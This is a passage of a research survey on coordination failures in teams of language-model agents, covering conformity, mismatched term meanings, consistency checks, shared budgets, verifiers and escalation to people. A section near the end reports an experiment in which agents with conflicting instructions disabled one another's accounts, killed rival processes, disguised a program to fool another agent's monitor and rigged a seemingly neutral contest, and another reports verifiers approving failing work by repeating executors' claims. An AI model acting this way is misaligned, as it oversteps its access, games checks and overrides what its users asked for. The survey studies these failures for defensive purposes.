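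Describing an agent as an authority can influence other agents as much as a majority does. In another experiment, five agents handled a medical case in turn. The second recommended the correct treatment under the guidelines, and the third, playing a senior doctor with strong biases, recommended a wrong one. The last two agents chose the correct treatment in all ten runs when their instructions didn't mention the doctor's standing. When they were told that the doctor was highly experienced, they chose the wrong one in all ten, even though they were also told that authorities can be mistaken.

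Discussion can also make agents more confident as they become less accurate. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents judging a claim about spiders. Four were right at first, with confidence between 0.59 and 0.63. The agents then repeatedly read a plausible but poorly supported explanation, and by the third round the group had agreed on the wrong answer. One agent went from being right with confidence 0.63 to being wrong with confidence 0.80.

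Huang and colleagues suggest weighting opinions by verifiable evidence, requiring a minority report that preserves the case against the majority, and calling for an outside check when opinions become suspiciously uniform. A single dissenter may not be enough to prevent conformity, however. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed an agent among seven peers and varied how many of them opposed the wrong answer. Large models conformed 7.1% of the time with no dissenters, and less with each one added. Small models conformed 27.8% of the time with no dissenters and 29.2% with one, and their rate fell sharply only as the dissenters approached a majority.

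### Giving in without being persuaded

When an agent changes its answer to match the group, a vote counts it as one more supporter. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether that support is real. In one of their 480 scenarios, a bank is considering a $5 million transfer that passes through newly created anonymous accounts. Four agents first decide separately whether to approve it, block it or send it for review. They then read comments that hint at what the group thinks without stating any decision, choose again, and guess what the other agents decided in private.

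The comments lowered the accuracy of all nine models. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 78% to 61%, and Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 77% to 29%. In 15% of scenarios for Gemini and 47% for Qwen, at least three of the four agents were right in private but at most one was right afterwards. Gemini's agents were wrong 77% of the time about what most of the others had decided in private. Neutral comments lowered accuracy much less, to 75% for Gemini.

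The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so these rates don't measure how often real teams mislead themselves in this way, but they are a reason to record each agent's judgement before discussion. When the agents saw one another's private decisions, most models returned to about their original accuracy, though Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. The models that recovered may have just copied a majority that was usually right. Still, a harness could automatically compare the private decisions with the final one, and request a reason or an outside check whenever the group abandoned its original majority.

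Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for traces of the original view inside the model. They asked agents to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Each answer depended on an unstated fact, here that the country is Spain. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on the model.

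As each agent began its second answer, the researchers translated the model's internal activity into the words it was close to producing. Among agents that had given in, the original country, or its equivalent in other questions, ranked in the top 100 words more often than an unrelated one. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

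Ni and Zou avoid calling this a hidden belief because the model could work out "Spain" from the question while preparing to answer "Rome". Even so, a change of answer is poor evidence that the agent has stopped using the facts behind its first one. Ni and Zou also found that when they hid Qwen3.5-4B's first answer from it, the model gave in 89% of the time instead of 8%. A harness that removes an agent's earlier judgement to save space could make it much more likely to follow the group, though this large effect comes from one small model.

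### The same words with different meanings

Agents can sincerely agree on a sentence and still disagree about what to do. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent telling another to flag high-risk cases. If the first means any case that raises a concern and the second flags only severe ones, both will think they are following the same policy.

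They propose testing important terms on examples before relying on them. Software shows both agents the same cases and asks whether the term applies, and the agents can answer yes, no or neither. Let $k$ be the number of cases on which both give a definite answer, $c$ the number on which those answers conflict, and $\hat p=c/k$. Because a small sample could look good by luck, the software computes an upper limit on the true rate of conflict:

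$$u=\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2k}+z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}+\dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{k}} .$$

Here $z$ depends on the required confidence and is about 1.645 for 95%. The software approves the term if $u$ is below a chosen threshold and both agents gave definite answers often enough. Important messages may then use only approved terms.

If the agents never conflict, the formula reduces to $u=z^2/(k+z^2)$. To show with 95% confidence that they conflict at most 5% of the time, they need at least 52 cases without a conflict. Finding a misunderstanding can take far fewer cases. If A and B each stated the price of one taxable item, they would discover at once that only A includes tax.

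In simulations where the agents used some terms differently, restricting them to approved terms lowered disagreement from 7.4% to 2.1%. When their meanings had nothing in common, the software correctly approved no terms in 95 of 100 runs, but this left the agents with no approved terms to communicate with. In a test with language models that moderated online content, the method roughly halved disagreement. Meanings can shift when a developer updates a model, so the researchers recommend repeating the tests.

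Similar wording is no substitute for such tests. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) examines pairs that repeatedly describe pictures to each other. People gradually develop shorter descriptions that are specific to their partner. The AI agents shared most of their vocabulary from the start, and agents that had never talked to each other shared just as much. Two copies of a model may use the same phrase because they learned it from the same training, without having agreed on what it means.

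*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents can interpret the words in a game in the same way and still fail to reach a shared choice, because they follow different strategies for using those words.

### Converging without responding to each other

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that appear to compromise, by moving towards each other's positions, are actually responding to each other. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose among nine places to look for food, where better rewards came with a higher risk from a predator. Each agent chose separately, the pair went to the midpoint, and both shared the result. The researchers gave the agents different attitudes to risk and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task.

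Cautious agents became bolder and bold agents more cautious, as people did. But people moved more when they were further from their partner, and they tended to reciprocate when the partner had just moved towards them. The agents responded to distance about a fifth as strongly, and the researchers detected no reciprocity in them. Agents were also more likely to compromise when doing so increased their own reward.

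The study used only Llama-3.3-70B, so other models may behave differently. The distinction matters when circumstances change. If A and B both chose the same design because it was the easiest to build, A may not adjust when B later runs into a problem with it. Developers could test this by changing one agent's position partway through a run and checking whether its partner responds.

### Restating the task before discussing it

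A harness can check whether two agents understand a task the same way by having each restate it before they talk. An agent that has already read its partner's interpretation may just repeat it. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how software could compare the restatements.

Two agents separately read the admission rules for a clinical trial, such as limits on age or blood pressure. One writes the numerical rules as a logical formula, and the other writes a program that decides who is eligible. Both must use the same names for the measurements. A proof checker then tests whether the formula and the program give the same result for every possible patient, so nobody needs to supply the correct answer in advance. If one agent admits patients aged 18 and the other admits only those over 18, the check fails.

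When both agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, they agreed on only 59.3% of the documents that could be compared. They contradicted each other on 26.4%, and on the other 14.3% one agent included rules that the other missed. Their instructions may explain part of this disagreement, because one agent had to follow the exact wording and the other had to infer limits that the text only implied. A newer pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on just 34.4%, so stronger models don't necessarily interpret a text the same way.

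The comparison is informative only if the agents work independently. When Maji gave both agents the same prepared list of facts, the check succeeded at the first attempt on 50 of 52 documents, because they had nothing left to interpret differently. In another case, an agent passed by having its program call its partner's formula. The proof was correct, but the agent had agreed only by copying. A harness should therefore keep each restatement hidden until both are finished.

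In the shop, A and B could each write down the invoice total they expect for three sample orders, including one from abroad and one with sales tax. If the totals differ, the agents know what to discuss before either writes any code. Even if the totals match, someone should compare at least one total with what the shop's owner wants.

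## Checking that separately correct parts fit together

Comparing two agents' restatements of a task shows whether those two agree. In a larger team, every pair can pass this comparison while the team's work as a whole is inconsistent.

### One beam in three units

Heng gives the example of three agents that each record the length of the same beam. The Design agent uses metres, the Fabrication agent millimetres and the Cost agent inches. The beam is 1 metre long, and Fabrication correctly records 1,000 mm. An inch is 25.4 mm, so Cost should receive 39.37 inches, but Fabrication divides by 25 and sends 40. Cost then correctly converts this back into metres for Design:

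$$1\ \text{m}\;\to\;1000\ \text{mm}\;\to\;\frac{1000}{25}=40\ \text{in}\;\to\;40\times 0.0254=1.016\ \text{m}.$$

Nothing looks wrong between Fabrication and Cost, because 40 inches is a plausible length and multiplying it by 25 gives exactly 1,000 mm. The error appears only after the length has gone around the whole loop and 1 m comes back as 1.016 m.

Looking up the length of an inch would also catch this. But agents often translate between things that no reference book covers, such as two companies' product categories. Translating an item all the way round the loop can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right translation.

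### When checking pairs is enough

The same thing can happen with requirements. Suppose A, B and a third agent, C, each decide whether prices in their part of the online shop include tax. A's choice must match B's, B's must match C's, and A's must differ from C's. The agents can meet any two of these requirements but not all three, because the first two force A and C to choose alike.

If the agents had already chosen their values, comparing those values would reveal the problem, because at least one pair would be breaking its rule. The agents miss the problem when each pair checks only that some acceptable arrangement exists. Heng notes that agents usually compare plans and constraints in this way rather than final values.

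Database researchers worked out decades ago when pairwise checks are enough. Suppose each agent has a table of the combinations of values it would accept. Two tables are consistent if one larger table could reproduce both. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved that if the overlaps between the tables contain no cycle, consistency between every pair guarantees that one table can reproduce them all. They also proved that if there is a cycle, some sets of tables pass every pairwise check and still don't fit together. Atserias and Kolaitis (2023) restate the theorem in *Consistency of Relations over Monoids*.

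*Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) gives the example of three tables in a chain, where the first shares a column with the second and the second shares a different column with the third. Pairwise checks are enough to show that all three tables are consistent. They are also enough when agents share items only with an orchestrator that holds all of those items. They are not enough when the sharing forms a cycle, as when A and B share one item, B and C share another, and A and C share a third. The three agents may still be consistent, but confirming this requires checking them all together.

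Checking larger groups doesn't restore the guarantee. In a ring of ten agents, nine neighbouring pairs might be required to make the same choice and the tenth pair to make different ones. Any nine of these requirements can be met together, so the contradiction appears only when all ten are checked at once. For some kinds of requirement, checking pairs is enough. If each agent proposes a time window for a release and every two windows overlap, some moment falls within all of them.

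### Finding an inconsistency and correcting it

For reversible translations such as unit conversions, software can check every loop without going round each one. It picks just enough links to connect all the agents without forming a loop, carries a value along them, and then compares the two ends of each remaining link. With $n$ connected agents and $m$ links, this takes

$$m-n+1$$

comparisons. The beam needs one. Ten agents that all translate for one another have 45 links and need 36 comparisons, although the network contains far more loops than that. Heng planted 600 errors in small networks, and this method found them all. Checking only loops of up to six links found 66%.

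The check shows that something is wrong but not which link to change. In the beam example, the loop would close if Fabrication divided by 25.4. It would also close if Cost converted at 0.025 metres to the inch, but then all three agents would be using the wrong length for an inch.

Finding the fewest changes that remove the contradiction can be very hard. Suppose a network has $m$ links, and each link requires its two agents to make opposite choices. Satisfying as many links as possible means dividing the agents into two groups with as many links as possible between them. If the best division has $k$ such links, the smallest correction changes the other $m-k$ requirements. In a triangle this is one requirement, but finding the best division of a large network is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Heng therefore recommends checking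 work before accepting it, when the harness can still refuse the change that would cause the contradiction.

Detecting that parts don't fit together can also be computationally hard. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) shows this for tables that can contain the same row several times, when the number of copies matters and the overlaps between the tables contain a cycle.

### Hidden collisions in merged work

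Heng looked for such contradictions in attempts to match the terms of seven vocabularies about academic conferences. Suppose one agent matches "author" in the first vocabulary to "writer" in the second, another matches "writer" to "contributor" in the third, and another matches "contributor" to "author of paper" in the first. Each match looks reasonable, but together they equate "author" with "author of paper", which have different meanings in the first vocabulary.

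Of 45 sets of matches that automated systems produced between 2018 and 2024, 23 contained a collision that no pairwise check could detect. Some collisions may be harmless, but matches involved in them were more often missing from a reference list made by experts.

Heng then gave language-model agents 40 merges that each contained a hidden conflict. In one arrangement, a single agent saw all the proposed matches. In the others, a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies. The last column shows F1, an accuracy measure that counts both wrong and missing matches.

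| Arrangement | Merges with a hidden collision | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees everything | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| Separate agents, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate agents, pairwise check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate agents, check of the whole | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

Checking the combined result removed all nine conflicts but made the result slightly less accurate. The software sent each conflict to every agent involved, and each agent dropped its own match. The agents removed 47 matches in total, when one well-chosen removal per conflict would have been enough.

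These results need some caution because Heng works at a company, Tote AI, and several of the experiments are small. The merging and budget experiments also used only one model, gpt-6-sol.

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write different functions for each of 51 small program components. The functions had to store data in the same form, but the agents had instructions to prefer different forms and couldn't see the code that set up the shared one. The combined components passed 58% of their tests when the agents had full descriptions of the functions, and 25% when they had only the functions' names and inputs. A single agent that could see the storage code passed 89% and 56% under the same two conditions. Some of the gap came from the hidden code and the opposing instructions, so it doesn't show how much dividing such work usually lowers the pass rate.

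Ordinary software compared the agents' two halves of a component before they were merged and warned where they disagreed. When the agents had the least information, 97% of the warnings were correct, compared with 44% when they had full descriptions of what the component should do. Giving the warnings to an agent that merged the code didn't help, but giving it the full descriptions raised the pass rate to 89%, perhaps because it could rewrite whatever didn't fit.

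### Limits that bind the whole team

Some requirements apply to more than two agents at once, so even a team with no cycles can break them. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, asked four agents to forecast which sector would produce the largest stock-market launch by an American AI start-up in 2026. Each agent saw a yes-or-no question about one sector, with "other" as the fourth. Exactly one answer could be yes, so the agents' probabilities should have summed to 1, but they summed to 2.50.

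Across 1,876 groups of related questions, 33% to 94% of the combined forecasts were inconsistent, depending on how the questions were related. These percentages include even small inconsistencies. Three remedies that relied on language models, including having another model combine the forecasts, failed or made things worse.

Software can correct such numbers easily. In the example, the smallest overall adjustment takes about 0.375 off each forecast, so there is no hard choice about which one to change. The corrected forecasts will sum to 1 but may still be inaccurate.

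Money and computing time have to be limited before the team uses them. Heng gave teams a shared limit of 20 command runs, and they kept to it only when software enforced it. Heng tried blocking the 21st run and also tried splitting the runs between two agents, with five trials of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Trials over the limit | Command runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
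| Team sees the live count | 4 of 5 | 29 in the median trial |
| Software refuses the 21st run | 0 of 5 | 20 |
| Software gives one agent 14 runs and another 6 | 0 of 5 | 20 at most |

Showing the count reduced spending a lot. The software that enforced the shared limit blocked between 1 and 32 extra attempts per trial, and the team's average score was about the same with it (0.87) as without it (0.86).

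To enforce a shared budget, a system has to check what is left and deduct from it in one step. If 10 units are left and two agents both check before either spends 6, both checks pass and the team spends 12. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran agents in parallel with a shared counter. They exceeded the limit in all 30 runs without a lock on the counter, but never when a lock let only one agent use it at a time. Khan also documents 63 incidents of overspending in 21 agent projects. The projects were chosen partly because they had such problems, so the incidents show that overspending recurs but not how common it is.

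An action's resource use may not be known in advance. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that reserves the maximum an action could use, then returns what the action didn't use. Without a reservation, another agent can use the same units between the check and the action. If no reliable maximum exists, one large request can still exceed the limit. *Agent Contracts* (2026) acknowledges that its software cannot prevent this and can only stop the requests that follow.

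### Who should hold the limit

The software that carries out the actions should enforce the limit, because it can refuse any action that would exceed it. An orchestrator that only sends advice can't block actions, even if it always knows the total. The planners in Heng's teams did not keep spending under control.

A single ledger lets the team use its budget wherever the work needs it, but every action has to go through the ledger. Fixed shares avoid this dependence, though one agent may run out while another has units left. An orchestrator can still decide the shares if software enforces them. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a team stays within its total if every agent $A$ satisfies

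$$c_A+\sum_i B_i\le B_A .$$

Here $B_A$ is the agent's budget, $c_A$ is the amount it spends on its own work, and $B_i$ are the budgets it gives to its subagents. Retries come out of the same budget, and the rule applies across any number of levels.

A person still needs to set the spending limit and decide on exceptions. If the team reaches the limit just before finishing, software can block the next action but can't decide whether the job is worth more money.

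### Results from a superseded source

Parts that fit together when an agent makes a plan may no longer fit when the software accepts the result. Heng tested this in a simple simulation without language models. Eight sources each fed three results, and every result recorded which revision of its source it had used. After planning, one source got a new revision with the same value. All the numbers were still right, but the three results that used that source now cited its old revision.

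Checks on the numbers accepted the outdated results in all eight cases. A list of outdated results drawn up during planning didn't help, because the revision came later. Software that reread the revision records just before acceptance blocked the outdated results every time, and so did an ordinary dependency tracker. An outdated citation may not matter in a rough cost estimate, but a safety certificate that cites a withdrawn test report may be invalid even if the new test gave the same result.

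An accepted change can also be undone later. In simulated customer service for a phone company, Heng reversed changes that agents had already made, without telling them. Agents with ordinary checks on their actions treated the job as done and succeeded in only 1 of 15 trials. When software detected the reversal and notified the agent once, the agent repeated the change and succeeded in all 15.

### What software cannot judge

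Software can correctly enforce the wrong limit. In Heng's first budget experiment, the limit that mattered was 20 commands, but the software counted entries in the task's ledger instead. The teams issued between 22 and 67 commands, and the safeguard made no difference.

Software also cannot take account of a change that nobody has recorded. If the owner cuts a budget from $10,000 to $5,000 in a conversation, but every agent's records still show $10,000, every check passes. An action within the budget may also be one the team has no permission to take. *Agent libOS* treats budget and permission as separate questions.

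Someone also has to judge whether the finished work meets requirements that no test covers, and agents are unreliable at this. In *TeamBench*, the operating system enforces three roles. A planner reads the full requirements but can't edit the work, an executor does the work from a shorter brief, and a verifier reads the requirements and decides whether to approve the result. Software then grades the result.

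When verifiers gave a verdict on failing work, they approved it 49% of the time. This rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash, so stronger models may do better. Verifiers often gave no verdict, and counting those cases as refusals lowers the overall rate to 22%. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished.

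In one comparison using Gemini 3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 percentage points, partly because verifiers sometimes spoiled good work by editing it. In Heng's reanalysis of other runs, removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. The two comparisons used different models, tasks and measures. The benchmark's default grading also requires a sign-off, so teams without a verifier may have failed for that reason alone.

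Adding a person to the team isn't enough either. When people worked with two agents in *TeamBench*, the typical session lasted three minutes, and 16 of 17 ended with approval. *TeamBench* suggests requiring evidence with each approval. In the shop, a verifier could be required to attach the result of a test order from abroad. The order would fail if the invoice page still called the old `get_price`.

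## Restoring a common task after a breakdown

Suppose a test order from abroad fails because B's invoice page still calls the old `get_price`. The failure shows the online shop's agents that something is wrong, but it doesn't restore their common task. Somebody has to trace the failure to A's change, tell the agents whose work depends on the function, choose one version, and check that they all use it.

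Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, describe long projects as a cycle in which partners build a shared understanding, act on it, drift apart and rebuild it. They argue that partners can't rebuild it from a shared record alone, because a plan may stay unchanged in the record after events have altered what it means for the work. Their framework draws on studies of two research teams and on their own work with agents, and they have not yet tested its predictions.

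### Noticing a change and finding its source

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SyncMind*, formally define what it means for an agent to fall behind its partners. Let $S_k$ be the real state of the project at time $T_k$, and $B_k$ the state the agent believes it to be in. An agent that started work at $T_i$ is out of sync at $T_k$ if at least one of these holds:

- between $T_i$ and $T_k$, somebody made an update $U$ that the agent doesn't know about;
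- $B_k\neq S_k$;
- work based on $B_k$ fails in $S_k$.

To recover, the agent has to identify $U$, learn what $U$ changed, and revise its belief until $B_n=S_n$ at some later time $T_n$. The first two conditions are so broad that an agent is out of sync even if it only missed a corrected spelling in a comment and has nothing to repair. The third condition matters most in practice, but an agent may not discover that it holds until something breaks.

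To test recovery, Guo and colleagues used the histories of 21 open-source projects. They replaced one function with an older version that no longer worked with the rest of the code, and gave an agent 30 turns to fix the problem. On 300 such tasks, the best of seven models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovered 28% of the time. It located the outdated function in 56% of tasks, so finding the function was often not enough to fix the problem.

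Agents could also ask a helper that knew about the update and the solution. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate to 34%, but no model used more than 5% of its turns to ask for help. Agents asked earlier in successful runs than in failed ones. But asking early may not cause success, since an agent may ask late because it is already stuck.

Working alone, GPT-4o mini recovered in about 4% of tasks, and in 5% when it could ask a helper questions. It recovered in 86% when it received the helper's complete instructions at the start. Those instructions explained the fix as well as the update, so the score doesn't show how much learning about the update helped by itself. It does show how much useful information the agent didn't ask for.

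These models date from 2024. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill on newer ones. When an agent reached the code it had to repair, software made a small edit there that conflicted with the task and sent a message saying the user had made it. The average success rate of nine models fell by 7.7 percentage points. It fell by less than two points for Claude Opus 4.8, which still solved 83% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5, which solved 79%. The tasks differ too much from SyncMind's to compare the scores directly, but the strongest current models apparently cope well with a change when somebody tells them about it.

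An agent can also have all the evidence of a divergence and fail to use it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists two failures of this kind. In one, an agent never goes back to test a partner's claim. In the other, the agent's own record contains every premise of a contradiction, but the agent never draws the conclusion that should limit what it does. More information is unlikely to help such an agent, but a checkpoint might help if it made the agent compare its plan with the record before continuing.

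Agents may also blame the wrong cause. Du and colleagues cite a report from the AI company Prime Intellect in which GPT-5.6 Sol saw unexpected changes to shared code and suspected that subagents were interfering, so it gave its research advisers read-only instructions. Restricting access can limit damage during an investigation, but the version history is better evidence of who changed what.

### How people repair a misunderstanding

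People repair many misunderstandings within a turn or two. In *Towards socially-competent and culturally-adaptive artificial agents*, Bassetti, Blanzieri and colleagues (2023) draw on studies of conversation to work out what a robot would need in order to do the same. A listener who has misunderstood usually doesn't know it, but their reply reveals the mistake to the speaker, who then has to raise the problem.

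In one example, a robot bartender asks whether a client wants white or brown sugar, and the client answers "Yes, please." The robot could ask "Both of them?" or "Do you prefer brown sugar then?" Bassetti and colleagues recommend the second question because it lets the client correct the answer without embarrassment.

This advice comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who argued that people maintain an "expressive order" alongside their task, protecting one another's "face" (their reputation and the respect others show them). For example, a customer who drops the sugar box on a bar counter makes a mess and also looks clumsy. The customer apologises, the bartender plays down the mistake, and the encounter goes on. People also tend to delay disagreement with a pause or a remark such as "I'm not sure I got it", which gives the other person a chance to correct the problem first.

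Bassetti and colleagues write about robots serving people, but the order of the steps is also useful to two coding agents, even though they have little need to protect each other's reputations. A knows what it meant by its notice about `get_price`, so it is well placed to recognise a misunderstanding in the first call B writes afterwards. A harness should therefore show A that call.

Politeness alone repairs very little between agents, because an apology doesn't fix broken code. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models tried less often than people to establish that they had been understood. They also cite evidence that models can clear up ambiguous wording and still miss a deeper disagreement about the task. For example, agents A and B might agree to write "net price" everywhere while B keeps adding tax a second time. Explicit rules help somewhat,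 as the added instructions in *PARLEY* did.

### Deciding whether to tell the team

An agent that finds a problem has to decide whether its partners need to know. In the 1990s, Tambe studied this question in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, using simulated helicopter pilots like those in the monitoring experiments. In one early failure, a commander ended an attack and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle on the route but told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary detour. The programmers wrote special rules for such cases, but new failures kept appearing.

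Tambe then built STEAM, a general model of teamwork based on joint persistent goals. These goals commit each pilot to letting its teammates know when a team plan has ended. Radio messages use resources and can be dangerous near an enemy, so each pilot weighs the drawbacks of sending one against the risk of staying silent.

Let $\tau$ be the probability that the teammates don't already know a fact, $C_m$ the cost if the team then miscoordinates, and $C_c$ the cost of a message. If ending the plan together is worth $B$ to the team, speaking is worth $B-C_c$ and silence is worth $B-\tau C_m$ on average. The pilot speaks if

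$$\tau\,C_m>C_c .$$

In good visibility, a pilot doesn't announce that the team has reached a point on its route, because the others have probably noticed and a misunderstanding would do little harm. It does report an enemy tank, even though the others have probably seen it too, because the harm would be very great if they hadn't.

The pilot may also be unsure whether an event really ends the plan. Let $\delta$ be the probability that it does, and $C_n$ the cost of interrupting the team for nothing. The pilot tells the team to end the plan if

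$$\delta\,\tau\,C_m>C_c+(1-\delta)\,C_n .$$

Otherwise, it may send a weaker message that the plan is under threat, which doesn't tell anyone to stop.

Suppose a broken invoice page would cost the shop 200 units, a message costs 1, and there is a 10% chance that B doesn't know about A's change. If the change certainly affects B, the expected loss from silence is 20, so A should speak. If there is only a 20% chance that it affects B, and stopping B unnecessarily would cost 10, the expected loss from silence is 4 and the expected cost of a stop message is 9. A should send a warning instead if it would prevent more than 1 unit of the expected loss.

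Tambe compared four STEAM pilots with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless team that communicated only when the stakes were high. The STEAM and cautious teams completed their mission under all six conditions, which included poor visibility and a higher penalty for sending messages. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck even under normal conditions. On a different mission, the reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, but it failed to coordinate properly when some helicopters arrived late.

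STEAM used only low, medium and high estimates, and it was built on the assumption that pilots in the same place saw the same things. That assumption fails for language-model agents because they have separate contexts. A harness that records what each agent has read can check whether B has the current version of `get_price`, which is better than having A guess. The room a message takes up in B's context should count against sending it.

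STEAM also sends each message only to the team or subteam that shares the affected plan, and includes the facts needed for the next plan. A pilot that sees a tank tells the others to stop following the route and evade, and gives the tank's position and direction. In its notice, A should likewise report that the old call no longer works and list the new inputs that `get_price` needs.

### Replacing an agent that has failed

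Sometimes a team can't continue because a member has failed. In one of Tambe's early runs, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. STEAM avoids this by recording how a team plan depends on its members' roles:

- Every role is necessary. The scouting plan fails without either the scouts or the company that waits for them.
- Any one role is enough. An attack can continue while at least one helicopter has ammunition.
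- One role depends on another. Pilots flying in formation depend on the lead helicopter.

If a failed role makes the plan impossible, the pilots begin a repair:

1. Each pilot works out which members or subteams, including its own, have the abilities that the role needs.
2. It rules out any whose current duties are too important to drop.
3. A suitable member or subteam takes over the role and announces this to the team.
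4. It gives up any old duties that conflict with the new role.

Repair is itself a team plan, so a pilot that learns repair is impossible has to tell the others. If nobody can replace a crashed scout, the company returns to base together.

When one language-model agent replaces another, the harness has to give the new agent the outstanding commitments along with the job. STEAM's pilots all have the same teamwork rules, and each keeps its own copy of the team's common beliefs, but a new coding agent knows only what is in its context. Du and colleagues give the example of agents A and B agreeing to update their code, rerun the tests and get a review before merging. Even if both keep this agreement perfectly, it doesn't automatically bind C when C replaces B.

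STEAM has no way to negotiate disagreements. If the pilots prefer different plans, they follow the leader's choice.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

The agents that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment had no leader to settle their contradictory instructions. In each episode, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a machine they shared. One had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. None initially knew about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

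The agents took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction, so they disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly searched for competing processes and shut them down. Some also disguised their own software. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

Anthropic distinguishes three ways in which the conflicts ended:

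- Force. One agent locked the others out, for example by removing their administrator rights.
- Passivity. All but one of the agents stopped taking part.
- Truce. All three agreed on a resolution.

Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

The 98% figure describes only how the Mythos 5 runs ended. In some of them, one agent first won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic found that models in the Mythos class often locked other agents out before they resolved the conflict productively, so a more capable agent can do a lot of damage before the conflict is settled.

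In many of the successful runs, the agents recognised that their partners had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They left notes in the shared files explaining the conflict, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a disguised background program). This apology was useful because it alerted the other agents to a hidden program they needed to know about.

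In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter with a contest to see which version performed best. In one, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected to win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

This meets the classical requirements for consensus, since all three agents settled on a language that one of them had proposed. But none of them had the authority to choose it. Anthropic counts any resolution that all the agents accept as a truce, so the 98% doesn't measure how often the agents respected their users' instructions.

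### When to stop and ask a person

Agents can safely settle many things among themselves. A practical test is who set the part of the task frame that would have to change. A and B chose how `get_price` works, so they can change it. The owner decided that the shop would sell abroad, so the agents should not drop that goal themselves, even if the function is hard to fix. The same applies to a constraint or a test of completion that came from a person. Agents should also ask a person when instructions from different people conflict, or when the next step can't be undone and they are unsure that it is permitted.

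A user may give instructions that conflict with each other. In 63% of the failed runs in *SWE-Touch*, the code attributed to the user remained at the end. Tan and colleagues scored these runs by the original tests, so keeping that code counted against the agent. In a real project, the user might have changed their mind, and the agent would do better to ask which instruction still applied.

Asking interrupts the user, and Anthropic acknowledges the tension: developers want agents that can work unsupervised but also stop when the instructions are ambiguous. Under an adapted version of STEAM's comparison, an agent should ask when the chance of choosing something the user wouldn't accept, multiplied by the harm this would do, exceeds the harm of interrupting the user. By this standard, it should usually ask which programming language to use for a whole system, but rarely what to name a variable.

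The question should state which instructions conflict, who gave them and what the agents have paused. As with reports of misconduct, the harness should hold the disputed work in the meantime. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent that withdrew left the program to whichever agent kept going, so withdrawing was not enough to protect its user's choice.

If no answer comes, the agents still don't have permission. Heng recommends that a harness treat an unresolved check as a request for new information and never as a pass.

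### Confirming that agents act on the correction

After the agents or a person have settled on one version, somebody corrects the shared record. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why that isn't enough. In its example, a purchasing agent must cancel an order if it learns that its approval has been revoked. Even when the record is correct, the agent might not have received the notice, or might have received it and bought the goods anyway. The agent might also cancel the order, but something could reverse the cancellation before the deadline.

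They call the fulfilment of such duties execution consistency. A checker can conclude that the agent violated its duty only after establishing four things:

- There was a problem, such as using an old approval after the agent could see the new one.
- The agent had a duty to respond, and the deadline has arrived.
- The log covers every place where a valid response could have appeared.
- The agent made no valid response, or its effect didn't last.

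If the log is incomplete and doesn't show a valid response, the right verdict is "undetermined". The missing entry could be the cancellation.

Yu and colleagues tested how often ordinary records leave out the evidence needed to tell whether a duty was fulfilled. They took 398 pairs of runs in which one run fulfilled a duty and the other violated it. They removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether an agent received a message, whether its action depended on that message, or whether a repair still held at the deadline. In 82% of pairs, the two records became identical, so no checker could tell the runs apart. Restoring the evidence made the runs distinguishable in 98% of these pairs. In one pair, both logs showed the same security repair, but a later rollback had undone it in one of the runs.

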